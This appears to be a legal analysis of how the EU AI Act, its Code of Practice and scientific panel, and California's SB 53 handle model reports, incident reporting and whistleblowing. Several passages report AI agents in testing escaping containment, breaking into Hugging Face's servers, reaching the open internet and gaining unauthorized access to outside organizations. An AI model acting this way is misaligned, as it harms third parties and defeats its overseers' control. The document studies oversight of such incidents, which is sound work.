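The legal criterion for systemic risk is "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Training a model with that much computation cost tens of millions of euros in 2024, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The European Commission's *Article 52*, the current legal text, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the criterion, or of learning that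 it will.

Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that developers allocate computing resources in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. The notification may therefore be due months before a release.

The notification only has to show that the model meets the criterion, and a figure for training computation would probably be enough. Article 52 does not require test results or the company's plans for using the model. A provider that considers its model safe despite its size can attach arguments for an exception, which the Commission can reject. The Commission can also designate a model itself, including after an alert from the scientific panel. The provider can then ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

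### Documents the AI Office can request

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model. They give it to the AI Office only on request. For models with systemic risk, signatories of the Code also keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its safety measures and the tests they ran, including the results. They must keep these for at least ten years after release.

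The AI Office, unlike Cal OES, can demand the evidence behind a filing it doubts, even years later. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a provider can be fined for responding with incomplete or misleading material.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities. The Act doesn't define "undue delay" as a number of days. In July 2025, while California legislators were still working on SB 53, only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

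The Act's definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

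The EU definition is much broader than California's. Serious property damage can qualify even if it is below $1 billion, and so can a breach of fundamental-rights law that causes no physical harm. However, the AI Act doesn't explain how severe harm must be to count as "serious", and DLA Piper reports that the industry has widely criticized the vague terms.

The definition also refers to an AI *system*, while Article 55 is about *models*. This seldom matters, because a model normally does harm through a product or agent built on it. It could matter if someone stole a model's weights from a company's servers, because no AI system would have malfunctioned and perhaps nobody would have been hurt yet.

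The Commission has published little guidance on these questions. Its draft guidelines on serious incidents, from September 2025, cover a separate duty for high-risk systems under Article 73 and expressly exclude the Article 55 duty (European Commission, 2025). In November 2025 it published a reporting template for models with systemic risk, which helps companies that have decided to report but offers little help in deciding whether they must. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

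OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that the threshold is unclear in practice. The company told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, although Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another security incident, "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

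### Who signed the Code

The Code of Practice replaces some of this vagueness with lists and deadlines. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published the final version in July 2025. Signatories can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, but the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

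The Commission keeps a public list of signatories. In August 2025 it included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were also missing from that first list.

A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Articles 52, 53 and 55 and show the Commission in some other way that it does. But it hasn't promised to send a model report, and its only deadline for reporting an incident is "without undue delay".

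### The framework

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, the EU counterpart of the framework that large developers publish in California. It describes how the company assesses systemic risks, what level of risk it accepts and who inside the company is responsible. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. A regulator could use that forecast to prepare for a dangerous model before the company trains it.

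The signatory must give the AI Office access to the unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. The office can therefore check what the signatory has blacked out in the public version.

### The model report

The main filing under the Code is the model report, which signatories must send to the AI Office by the time they place a model on the market. They may redact it only where national security laws require. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has published a copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which sets out what the report must contain.

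The company must justify in detail its conclusion that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and describe the conditions under which that conclusion would stop being true. It must provide all test results relevant to those risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must supply more samples if the AI Office asks. Choosing samples at random makes it harder for the company to leave out embarrassing ones.

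In the report, the company also describes how it has used the model to develop, oversee or test other models, and how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. It attaches any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. It must also report changes that affect safety work more widely, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail.

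A model report is far more detailed than SB 53 requires a quarterly summary to be. Model reports also cover models that SB 53 does not, including any of Anthropic's 2026 models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification, for example a serious incident, a near miss or new tools that make the model more capable. It should complete the update within a "reasonable amount of time" and send it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. An update is confirmed only when the signatory has completed its own approval process, so a slow internal committee could delay an awkward update for weeks. If the signatory deliberately changes a model, it must complete the update before it releases the change. It must also update the reports on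 its most capable released models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe to a model that the signatory has already assessed.

Suppose a new signatory learns on 4 January 2027 that a model in training will pass 10^25 operations, and plans to release it on 1 June. The company must notify the Commission by 18 January. If it notifies on that day, it must approve its framework by 15 February and show it to the AI Office by 22 February. The model report is due on 1 June. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, by 22 June, as long as it promptly provides an interim report with its main justification.

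The AI Office would know about the model more than four months before the public did. But for most of that time, it might know only how much computing power the training used and what the company's general procedures were. The company would send the detailed evidence on release day or three weeks later, too late for officials to raise objections before customers had the model.

### Deadlines for incidents

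The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. They start when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonably likely suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough without proof. The first six entries in the table cover routine filings and the Act's general rule on incidents, and the rest cover the Code's incident reports.

| Filing | Deadline | Who must meet it |
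|---|---|---|
| Notification that a model meets the systemic-risk criterion | Two weeks after it does, or after the provider learns that it will | All providers of such models |
| Technical documentation | When the AI Office requests it | All providers |
| Serious incident, under the Act alone | "Without undue delay" | All providers of models with systemic risk |
| Framework | Approved within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release; sent within five business days of approval | Signatories |
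| Model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Signatories |
| Updated model report | Within five business days of approval; at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Signatories |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days | Signatories |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of model weights | Five days | Signatories |
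| Death of a person | 10 days | Signatories |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Signatories |
| Follow-up on an unresolved incident | At least every four weeks | Signatories |
| Final report | Within 60 days of resolving the incident | Signatories |

The first report must cover the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, the company's response, and any actions the company recommends to the authorities. If the company doesn't yet know some of this, it must record what is missing. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including which safeguards failed and the inputs that led to the model's behavior. The American laws don't require a follow-up report of this kind.

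The five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches may be harder to enforce than it looks. The Act's list of serious outcomes doesn't include cyberattacks or stolen weights, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. A signatory could therefore argue that it only has to report an attack that caused a listed harm. The Commission could answer that the deadline would make little sense if breaches weren't reportable, and that a serious attack will often cause a listed harm.

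In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This was a serious breach in the ordinary sense, but it is less clear whether it was "serious harm to property", since Hugging Face still had its code afterwards.

Constantin also reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw models in testing reach the open internet, and that staff let the evaluation continue after a second alert on 27 June. The May episode might be what the Code calls a near miss, a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories must consider near misses when assessing risk, but they have no separate deadline for reporting them. A near miss may oblige a signatory to update its model report, and the AI Office might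 not hear about the near miss until that update arrives.

### Confidentiality and requests for documents

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the Act, to respect the confidentiality of the information they receive. In particular, it protects trade secrets and source code, investigations, and public and national security. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it against cyberattacks and must delete it once they no longer need it. A recital in the Code confirms that Article 78 covers what signatories send the AI Office.

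Unlike California's law, Article 78 does not completely exempt documents from public-records requests. Under the EU's general access rules, Regulation 1049/2001, anyone who lives in the EU can ask the Commission for a document, including one it received from a company. The Commission must then decide whether one of the regulation's exceptions applies.

Several exceptions to public access would probably apply to these reports. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, regardless of any public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If only some passages are sensitive, it must release the rest. The Commission normally consults the company that wrote the document but makes the decision itself.

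Suppose a journalist asked for the initial report on a cyberattack by an AI model. The Commission would have 15 working days to answer, and could extend that by another 15. It might withhold how the model broke in but release the dates and the model's name. If it refused everything, the journalist could ask it to reconsider, and then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court.

EU case law supports arguments both for and against disclosing model reports. In 2020, the Court of Justice let the European Medicines Agency release a clinical study report over the objections of the drug company PTC Therapeutics, which had not shown specifically how disclosure would hurt it. Model reports are similar in some ways, since they also contain a company's evidence that its product is acceptably safe. But the courts have let the Commission presume that its files in competition and state-aid cases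 are confidential as a whole. If the Commission opens formal proceedings against an AI company, it could claim the same presumption for the reports in the case file. No EU court appears to have ruled on a request for an AI company's safety filings.

Unlike the public, a company under investigation is covered by rules on access to the Commission's file. These rules are in an implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026, which also has rules on protecting confidential information in the file, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

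### What becomes public

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The Act sets no deadline for first publishing the list, and the Commission does not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but they also warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Without the list, outsiders can't tell which models the Commission considers covered, or whether a company has successfully argued that its model should be exempt. Even a complete list might omit an unreleased model, because the model's existence could be confidential business information.

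Under the Code, signatories also publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove material that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a model report must at least describe in general terms the risk assessment results and the safeguards. A company doesn't have to publish one if the model counts as similarly safe to a model it has already assessed.

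The condition gives companies considerable discretion over what to publish. But the commitment would have almost no effect if a signatory could refuse to publish just because the AI Office already has the full report and can assess the risk itself. Independent researchers and businesses that build on the model can also find risks, and they need some information to do so. Signatories are also supposed to interpret the Code's terms in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which favors publishing more. In a doubtful case, though, the company decides first.

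The condition matters less for a large developer's biggest models, because California's SB 53 requires the company to publish a framework and a transparency report whether or not that would reduce any risk. It matters more for a model trained with, say, 5 × 10^25 operations, which needs no transparency report in California. The EU summary might then be the only safety document that a law or code prompted the company to publish. The EU AI Act separately requires a public summary of the content used to train each general-purpose model, as the certification company Nemko Digital notes, but that summary is not about safety.

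The AI Office has no duty to publish aggregate findings on incidents or model reports. Officials must publish their assessment of whether the Code is adequate, and the Commission must publish a general review of the Act by August 2029. Neither has to give the number of serious incidents or describe what model reports have revealed. California and New York will both require annual reports with anonymized information on incidents. The EU collects the most detailed evidence of the three but is required to tell the public the least about it. Article 78 would probably allow the office to release totals voluntarily if nobody could work out a company's secrets from them.

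### Models in testing and models nobody releases

The two incidents that brought the AI Office's rules into the news in 2026 both happened during tests. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to a model while it is being tested.

The argument that the systemic-risk duties do not apply before a model's release is based on the Act's wording. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the Act defines the provider of such a model as a company that places it on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026),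 a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the definitions together make release the trigger for all the systemic-risk duties, including incident reports. On this reading, OpenAI had no duties to the AI Office over the conduct of its unreleased model, which carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers made the same objection in October.

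The reply relies on other provisions that would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. Article 52 requires notification as soon as a provider knows that a model *will* meet the criterion, which can happen before training ends. Article 55, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. In its 2024 questions and answers, the Commission acknowledged the exemption but took the view that many of the duties apply during the development of models intended for the market. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, describes a related theory, from people familiar with the Commission's plans, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

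The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI's test does not seem to have met that definition when the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, because nobody at OpenAI intended them to leave the laboratory.

The reply works best for a model that the provider later releases, because the provider must then show that it assessed the risks properly, and an escape during testing is relevant to that. The reply is weaker for incident reports than for risk assessments, because Article 55 mentions "development" in the duty to assess risks but not in the duty to report incidents. A provider could accept that it must manage the risks of testing but deny that it must report what went wrong in a test.

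Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. This is plausible because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already released, so OpenAI could hardly deny that a model covered by the Act had taken part. If all the agents had run on the unreleased model, OpenAI would have had a much better argument that no covered model took part.

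The Code goes further than the Act's text on this point. Signatories recognize that they should manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before release, and they commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. But the Code is a means of complying with the Act, and the Commission would struggle to fine a signatory for breaking a commitment that goes beyond the Act's duties.

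The Act is even harder to apply to models that a company keeps for its own use. A recital says that the Act's duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's public chatbot might be essential to that product, while one that only helps researchers design experiments probably wouldn't be. The recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals can guide a court's interpretation but can't create a duty that the articles leave out.

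Even if the Act applied to such a model, the Code would not require a report on it, because a model report is due when the model reaches the market. The AI Office might still receive some information indirectly, because the report on a released model must describe the AI systems that the company plans to use to develop it further, and how its more advanced future models may differ from its current ones. California's quarterly summary, by contrast, covers frontier models that a company uses internally and never intends to release.

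## How the EU scientific panel can raise an alarm

The AI Office can get a formal warning about a model from someone other than the company that made it. The EU AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, and a majority of its members can, without the office's permission, send it a "qualified alert" about any general-purpose model they suspect of posing a serious risk. The alert goes only to the AI Office, and the public might never hear about it.

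### Who sits on the panel

Article 68 of the Act provides for the panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out how it works. The panel advises the AI Office on how to test general-purpose models and which ones pose systemic risk, and it can help national authorities enforce the Act. It can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway.

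The Commission appointed a full panel of 60 on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Eleven members come from elsewhere, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; the maximum is twelve. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair, according to the Commission's page on the panel.

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025) that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime. But the panel's members were appointed late, so for ten of those 12 months there was no panel to send alerts.

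During their terms, panel members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Former employees of AI companies can join. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required candidates to declare relevant jobs, consulting and research funding from the past five years, as well as current investments. The Commission publishes the selected members' declarations.

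The panel is more independent of the companies than of the Commission. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the panel's Secretariat. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality. It pays members only for tasks the AI Office requests, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are apparently unpaid for that work.

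### What an alert needs

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the European Commission an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground would be useful if a provider had failed to notify the Commission, or if a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations turned out to be as capable as larger ones.

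The panel only needs to suspect a risk, but the risk must be concrete and identifiable. A general worry that AI is advancing too fast would not be enough. The risk must also exist "at Union level". Article 90 doesn't specify how widespread that is, so it is unclear whether a threat to one country's power grid would qualify.

The alert must name a point of contact at the provider, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. It must also include anything else the panel considers relevant, such as information that members have gathered themselves.

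A simple majority of the panel's members must approve an alert. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, even if some members don't vote. According to the European Commission's regulation, an alert needs a majority because of its possible implications for the provider.

The panel's rules of procedure could make alerts easier to approve. They must cover voting, including a "silence procedure", which normally treats members who don't object by a deadline as agreeing. If the panel used this procedure for alerts, members who didn't respond would no longer block them. However, the Secretariat proposes the rules and must agree to them, so the office that receives alerts also helps decide how the panel approves them.

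Once the members have approved an alert, they send it through a secure online interface, where they can later correct or withdraw it.

### What the AI Office must do

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. If it asks for more information, the alert isn't complete until that information arrives, so repeated requests could delay a decision.

If the office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request documents from the provider, evaluate the model or ask the provider to reduce the risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk. The Commission does not have to take any of these steps, because Article 90 states only that it "may" use its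 powers.

If the office decides not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation doesn't require it to give the panel reasons or to tell the Board. This is strange, because the office has to do both when it refuses a panel request for a company's documents. The panel could presumably send a new alert with better evidence, but it might have to guess what was wrong with the old one.

### From a suspicion to an evaluation

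Suppose that on 11 January 2027 a panel member who studies cyberattacks tests a chatbot that anyone in Europe can use. The chatbot writes working attacks on control software that water companies in nine EU countries rely on. The provider had stated in its published safety summary that the model could not write such attacks.

Two colleagues repeat the test and get the same result, and the three of them draft an alert. On 1 February, 34 of the 60 members vote for it and the panel sends it to the AI Office. On 8 February the office asks for full records of the tests. The panel supplies them on 12 February, which completes the alert and gives the office until 26 February to decide.

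On 26 February, the office informs the Board, and the Commission asks the provider for its own test results. After consulting the chair, the Secretariat appoints a panel member as rapporteur to lead the work of advising the Commission, along with two contributors. If the provider's answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself and may appoint panel members to help. The member who first tested the chatbot would be an obvious choice. But if she were already advising the Commission on the case, the Commission would have to consider whether she could do both jobs impartially.

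Forty-six days pass between the first test and the decision, but the regulation sets a time limit only for the last 14. Neither Article 90 nor the regulation requires anyone to warn the water companies.

### How the panel gets evidence

Anyone could have run the test in this example, because the chatbot was public. Members would find it much harder to support a suspicion about a company's security, or about a model that only its staff can use.

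If at least three panel members ask, the chair may have the Secretariat organize a hearing with outside experts, companies or other interested groups, for example to prepare an alert. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. Publishing this would help the public, but it would also tell the company concerned what the panel was looking into.

If the panel needs documents from a company, it must ask the European Commission to request them under Article 91(3) of the Act. The rapporteur for the panel's task sends the request to the AI Office once at least a third of the panel's members (20 of 60) have approved it. The Commission's regulation requires the rapporteur to show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request is no broader than necessary. The office has two weeks to decide once the request is complete. It can refuse if it considers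 the request disproportionate, for example because trade secrets need protection.

Members who start work on an alert themselves may not be able to use this route, because only a rapporteur can make the request and members can't appoint one. The Commission or the Secretariat appoints the rapporteur (the regulation names each of them in different places).

If the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and the contributors can read them, for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise in writing to use them only for the stated purpose and explain how the group will keep them confidential. An alert based on these documents would still need 31 votes. With two contributors, at least 28 of those votes would have to come from members who hadn't read the documents and were relying on their colleagues' account.

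The panel also has no right to read the model reports and incident reports that companies already send to the AI Office, because the regulation gives it access only to documents that the Commission obtains at its request. The office could probably share these reports with panel members who need them for a task, subject to the confidentiality rules in Article 78, but the members couldn't require it to. The experts best able to spot a weak safety argument in a report may therefore never see that report.

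### Whether the panel can warn the public

The panel has no express power to issue a public warning about a particular model. The regulation's list of what the Secretariat must publish doesn't include qualified alerts. Members have more freedom when they make other kinds of statement.

| Kind of statement | Publication | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | Not required, but not expressly barred | In practice, the AI Office and the rest of the Commission |
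| Opinion or recommendation | Required, with exceptions for business secrets and the EU's strategic interests | The Secretariat |
| A member's own statement based on public information | Allowed | The member |
| A member's statement that reveals confidential information from panel work | Barred | The Commission can dismiss a member who makes one |

The Secretariat arguably must publish alerts too. It has to publish "opinions or recommendations" that the panel gives while performing its tasks under Article 68(3), and alerting the AI Office is one of those tasks. An alert contains the panel's opinion of a model. The European Commission also stated in its call for experts that the panel's work would be transparent, except on the grounds in the EU's general rules on access to documents.

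Publishing an alert is probably optional. The same call lists "recommendations, opinions or qualified alerts" separately, and the regulation covers alerts in a separate chapter, which doesn't mention publication. A journalist could still ask the Commission for a copy of an alert under the general access rules, but the exceptions that protect company filings could apply to it too.

The regulation doesn't expressly forbid the panel from publishing an alert itself, but the Secretariat controls the official website and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Members would also have to remove anything confidential. The regulation doesn't specify whether the existence of an alert is confidential, so a cautious member would probably assume that it is.

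An opinion is the panel's best official way to warn the public. Members can start one on their own initiative, and the Secretariat must publish it "without undue delay". In the water example, the panel could write that some publicly available models can now attack common industrial control software, without naming the chatbot or describing the attacks. Water companies could then check their systems. But the warning would be less useful to the chatbot's business customers, who wouldn't know it was about the product they had bought.

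The Secretariat can withhold an opinion that would disclose "strategic interests of the Union", a phrase the regulation doesn't define. An official could perhaps stretch it to cover an embarrassing opinion about a leading European company. The regulation also doesn't specify what to do when only one paragraph of an opinion is sensitive, although the sensible answer is to remove that paragraph and publish the rest.

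Members serve in a personal capacity, and the regulation doesn't stop them from giving interviews or publishing research. But they can't reveal confidential information they acquired through the panel's work, and they sign a declaration to that effect. Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty extends the duty of professional secrecy beyond their terms, so a member couldn't resign in protest and publish a company's documents.

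The member who tested the chatbot could publish her results under her own name, since the model was public and she needed no special access. Publishing before she drafted an alert would be safest, so that nobody could claim the findings came from panel work. She couldn't reveal what the provider later told the Commission. If the AI Office closed the alert, she could still say that the model was dangerous, but she might not be free to say that most of the panel had agreed with her.

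### The arguments for private and public alerts

The best reason to keep an alert private is that it may describe a danger nobody has fixed. If the panel announced that a certain chatbot could disable water pumps, criminals would know which product to try, while water companies might need weeks to update their software. For the same reason, security researchers often give a company time to repair a flaw before they publish it.

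An alert can also be wrong, because the panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk. A company could lose customers after a public accusation by a majority of 60 prominent experts, before anyone had checked the evidence. To avoid this, members might demand near-certainty before voting for an alert, which would defeat the purpose of an early warning.

But under a private system, almost everything depends on the AI Office. It can close an alert without explaining why, and even the member states might not find out. An understaffed office, or one under political pressure not to upset a company or a foreign government, could ignore a sound warning with few consequences for itself. Making alerts public would make that harder. It would also warn hospitals, utilities and governments outside the EU, which may be using the same model and could protect themselves.

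An independent warning is also valuable because so much of the system relies on companies' reports about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a November open letter from The Future Society and two other groups. The signatories said that providers' most demanding obligations rely on self-reporting, and they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including their test results.

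Delaying publication would answer most of the objections. The Secretariat could publish each alert, with the AI Office's reasons, once the office had closed it or finished its investigation. It would leave out any details that could still help an attacker. The company would have had a chance to fix the problem, and readers would see the official response alongside the accusation. In urgent cases, the office could privately warn the organizations at risk before publication. The Commission could probably do much of this under the current regulation, but a firm duty to publish would require amending it.

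### What the panel has done so far

As of early December 2026, neither the panel nor the Commission appears to have announced a qualified alert or published a panel opinion. This is fairly good evidence that the panel hasn't finished an opinion, because the Secretariat would have to publish it unless an exception applied. It is much weaker evidence that the panel hasn't sent an alert, because the public record might look the same if the panel had sent one in August and the AI Office had closed it two weeks later.

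But the panel still seems to be getting started. It held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members spent the afternoon on the scope of their initial work in areas such as cyber risk, loss of control, harmful manipulation and biological weapons.

The panel's known influence so far has come through advice. On 9 October, 12 weeks after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, the panel held a special meeting on loss of control. Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told members the AI Office had sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models.

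The panel then contributed questions to the office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether any of these breaches had affected the EU, and how they had changed their safety practices as a result. Those questions cover incidents the companies might not have considered reportable. The office was already investigating, so an alert about the same events would have added little except a formal record that most of the panel was worried.

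Alerts may matter more for a risk that the office hasn't noticed. The panel's members probably talk to AI Office staff often enough to raise most concerns informally, which is quicker than collecting 31 votes but doesn't start a two-week deadline. Ó hÉigeartaigh also briefed the member states' representatives about the panel on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

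### Expert advice in California and New York

California's SB 53 doesn't create a comparable panel. The state's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on the law's definitions and could, for example, advise lowering the computing threshold because smaller models have become dangerous. But SB 53 doesn't give the department a procedure for warning Cal OES about a particular model.

California governors have instead brought in experts when they wanted advice. The group that Newsom convened in 2024 shaped SB 53, and the consultation he ordered in September 2026 led to the November recommendations. Both influenced policy in a way that no panel alert yet has. But they dealt with what the law should be, and a governor can choose not to consult experts at all.

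Outside experts in California also have little access to the confidential filings unless Cal OES hires them. Those who haven't seen the filings can speak freely without risk of leaking them.

New York's RAISE Act does not appear to create an expert panel either. The DFS office can presumably consult scientists before it recommends changes to the law in its annual report. If a scientist in either state concluded that a model was dangerous, she could write to the responsible office or go to the press. Officials would not have to decide how to respond within two weeks, as they do in the EU.

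## Reports from employees and the public

An authority that hears only from a developer can check whether the developer's account is consistent, but it can't see what the account leaves out. Suppose a company assesses an internal model three times and the third assessment goes badly. If its quarterly summary describes only the first two, Cal OES couldn't learn from the summary that the third exists. An engineer who worked on the third assessment could tell the state about it.

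Developers sometimes first learn of an incident from outsiders. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, recounts OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI has since told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. Employees who ran those tests could tell investigators which records to ask for.

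### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53's whistleblower rules are in California's Labor Code, starting at section 1107. They give the strongest rights to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition doesn't list job titles. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), describes a broad reading that would include anyone with information-security duties and a narrow one limited to safety staff who work on catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks the law probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to decide.

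A covered employee can report that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this. The report can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Cal OES isn't on the list, although it receives developers' own filings.

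Covered employees can report dangers from models too small for the rest of SB 53 to cover. The Labor Code's definition of catastrophic risk applies to any foundation model that a frontier developer works on, not only to those trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a frontier developer trained a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 operations, it would not have to report on that model to the state, but a covered employee could still warn the Attorney General.

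Other employees have to rely on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. It protects them when they report a suspected violation of law to any government agency, including Cal OES.

| Who reports | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | A breach of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee | Not protected | Protected |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected, unless a court treats the person as an employee |

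The last row shows a serious gap, because companies often hire contractors to test their models. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

LawAI also objects to the definition of catastrophic risk, under which a danger to 49 people would not qualify. It worries that employees will stay silent because they can't estimate the harm from a new kind of risk. The "reasonable cause" standard should help, but an employee whose career is at stake may still want a lawyer's opinion before reporting a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law.

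### Reporting a missing or misleading filing

LawAI considers the number of new things employees can report to be SB 53's major success. The law turned developers' safety filings into legal duties, so any employee can now report a company that:

- made an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use but never sent Cal OES a summary;
- missed the 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident;
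- made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk;
- broke a promise in its published framework.

An employee may not know whether the company has reported an incident. LawAI points out that this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have, since a worried employee might otherwise go to the Attorney General.

The developer's legal duties limit what these rights cover. If SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report its models' escape onto the open internet in May 2026, an employee couldn't complain that the company had missed a reporting deadline. A covered employee would instead have needed reasonable cause to believe that the episode revealed a catastrophic danger, or that OpenAI had broken its SB 53 framework. The Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, but breaking a policy outside that framework would not in itself violate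 SB 53.

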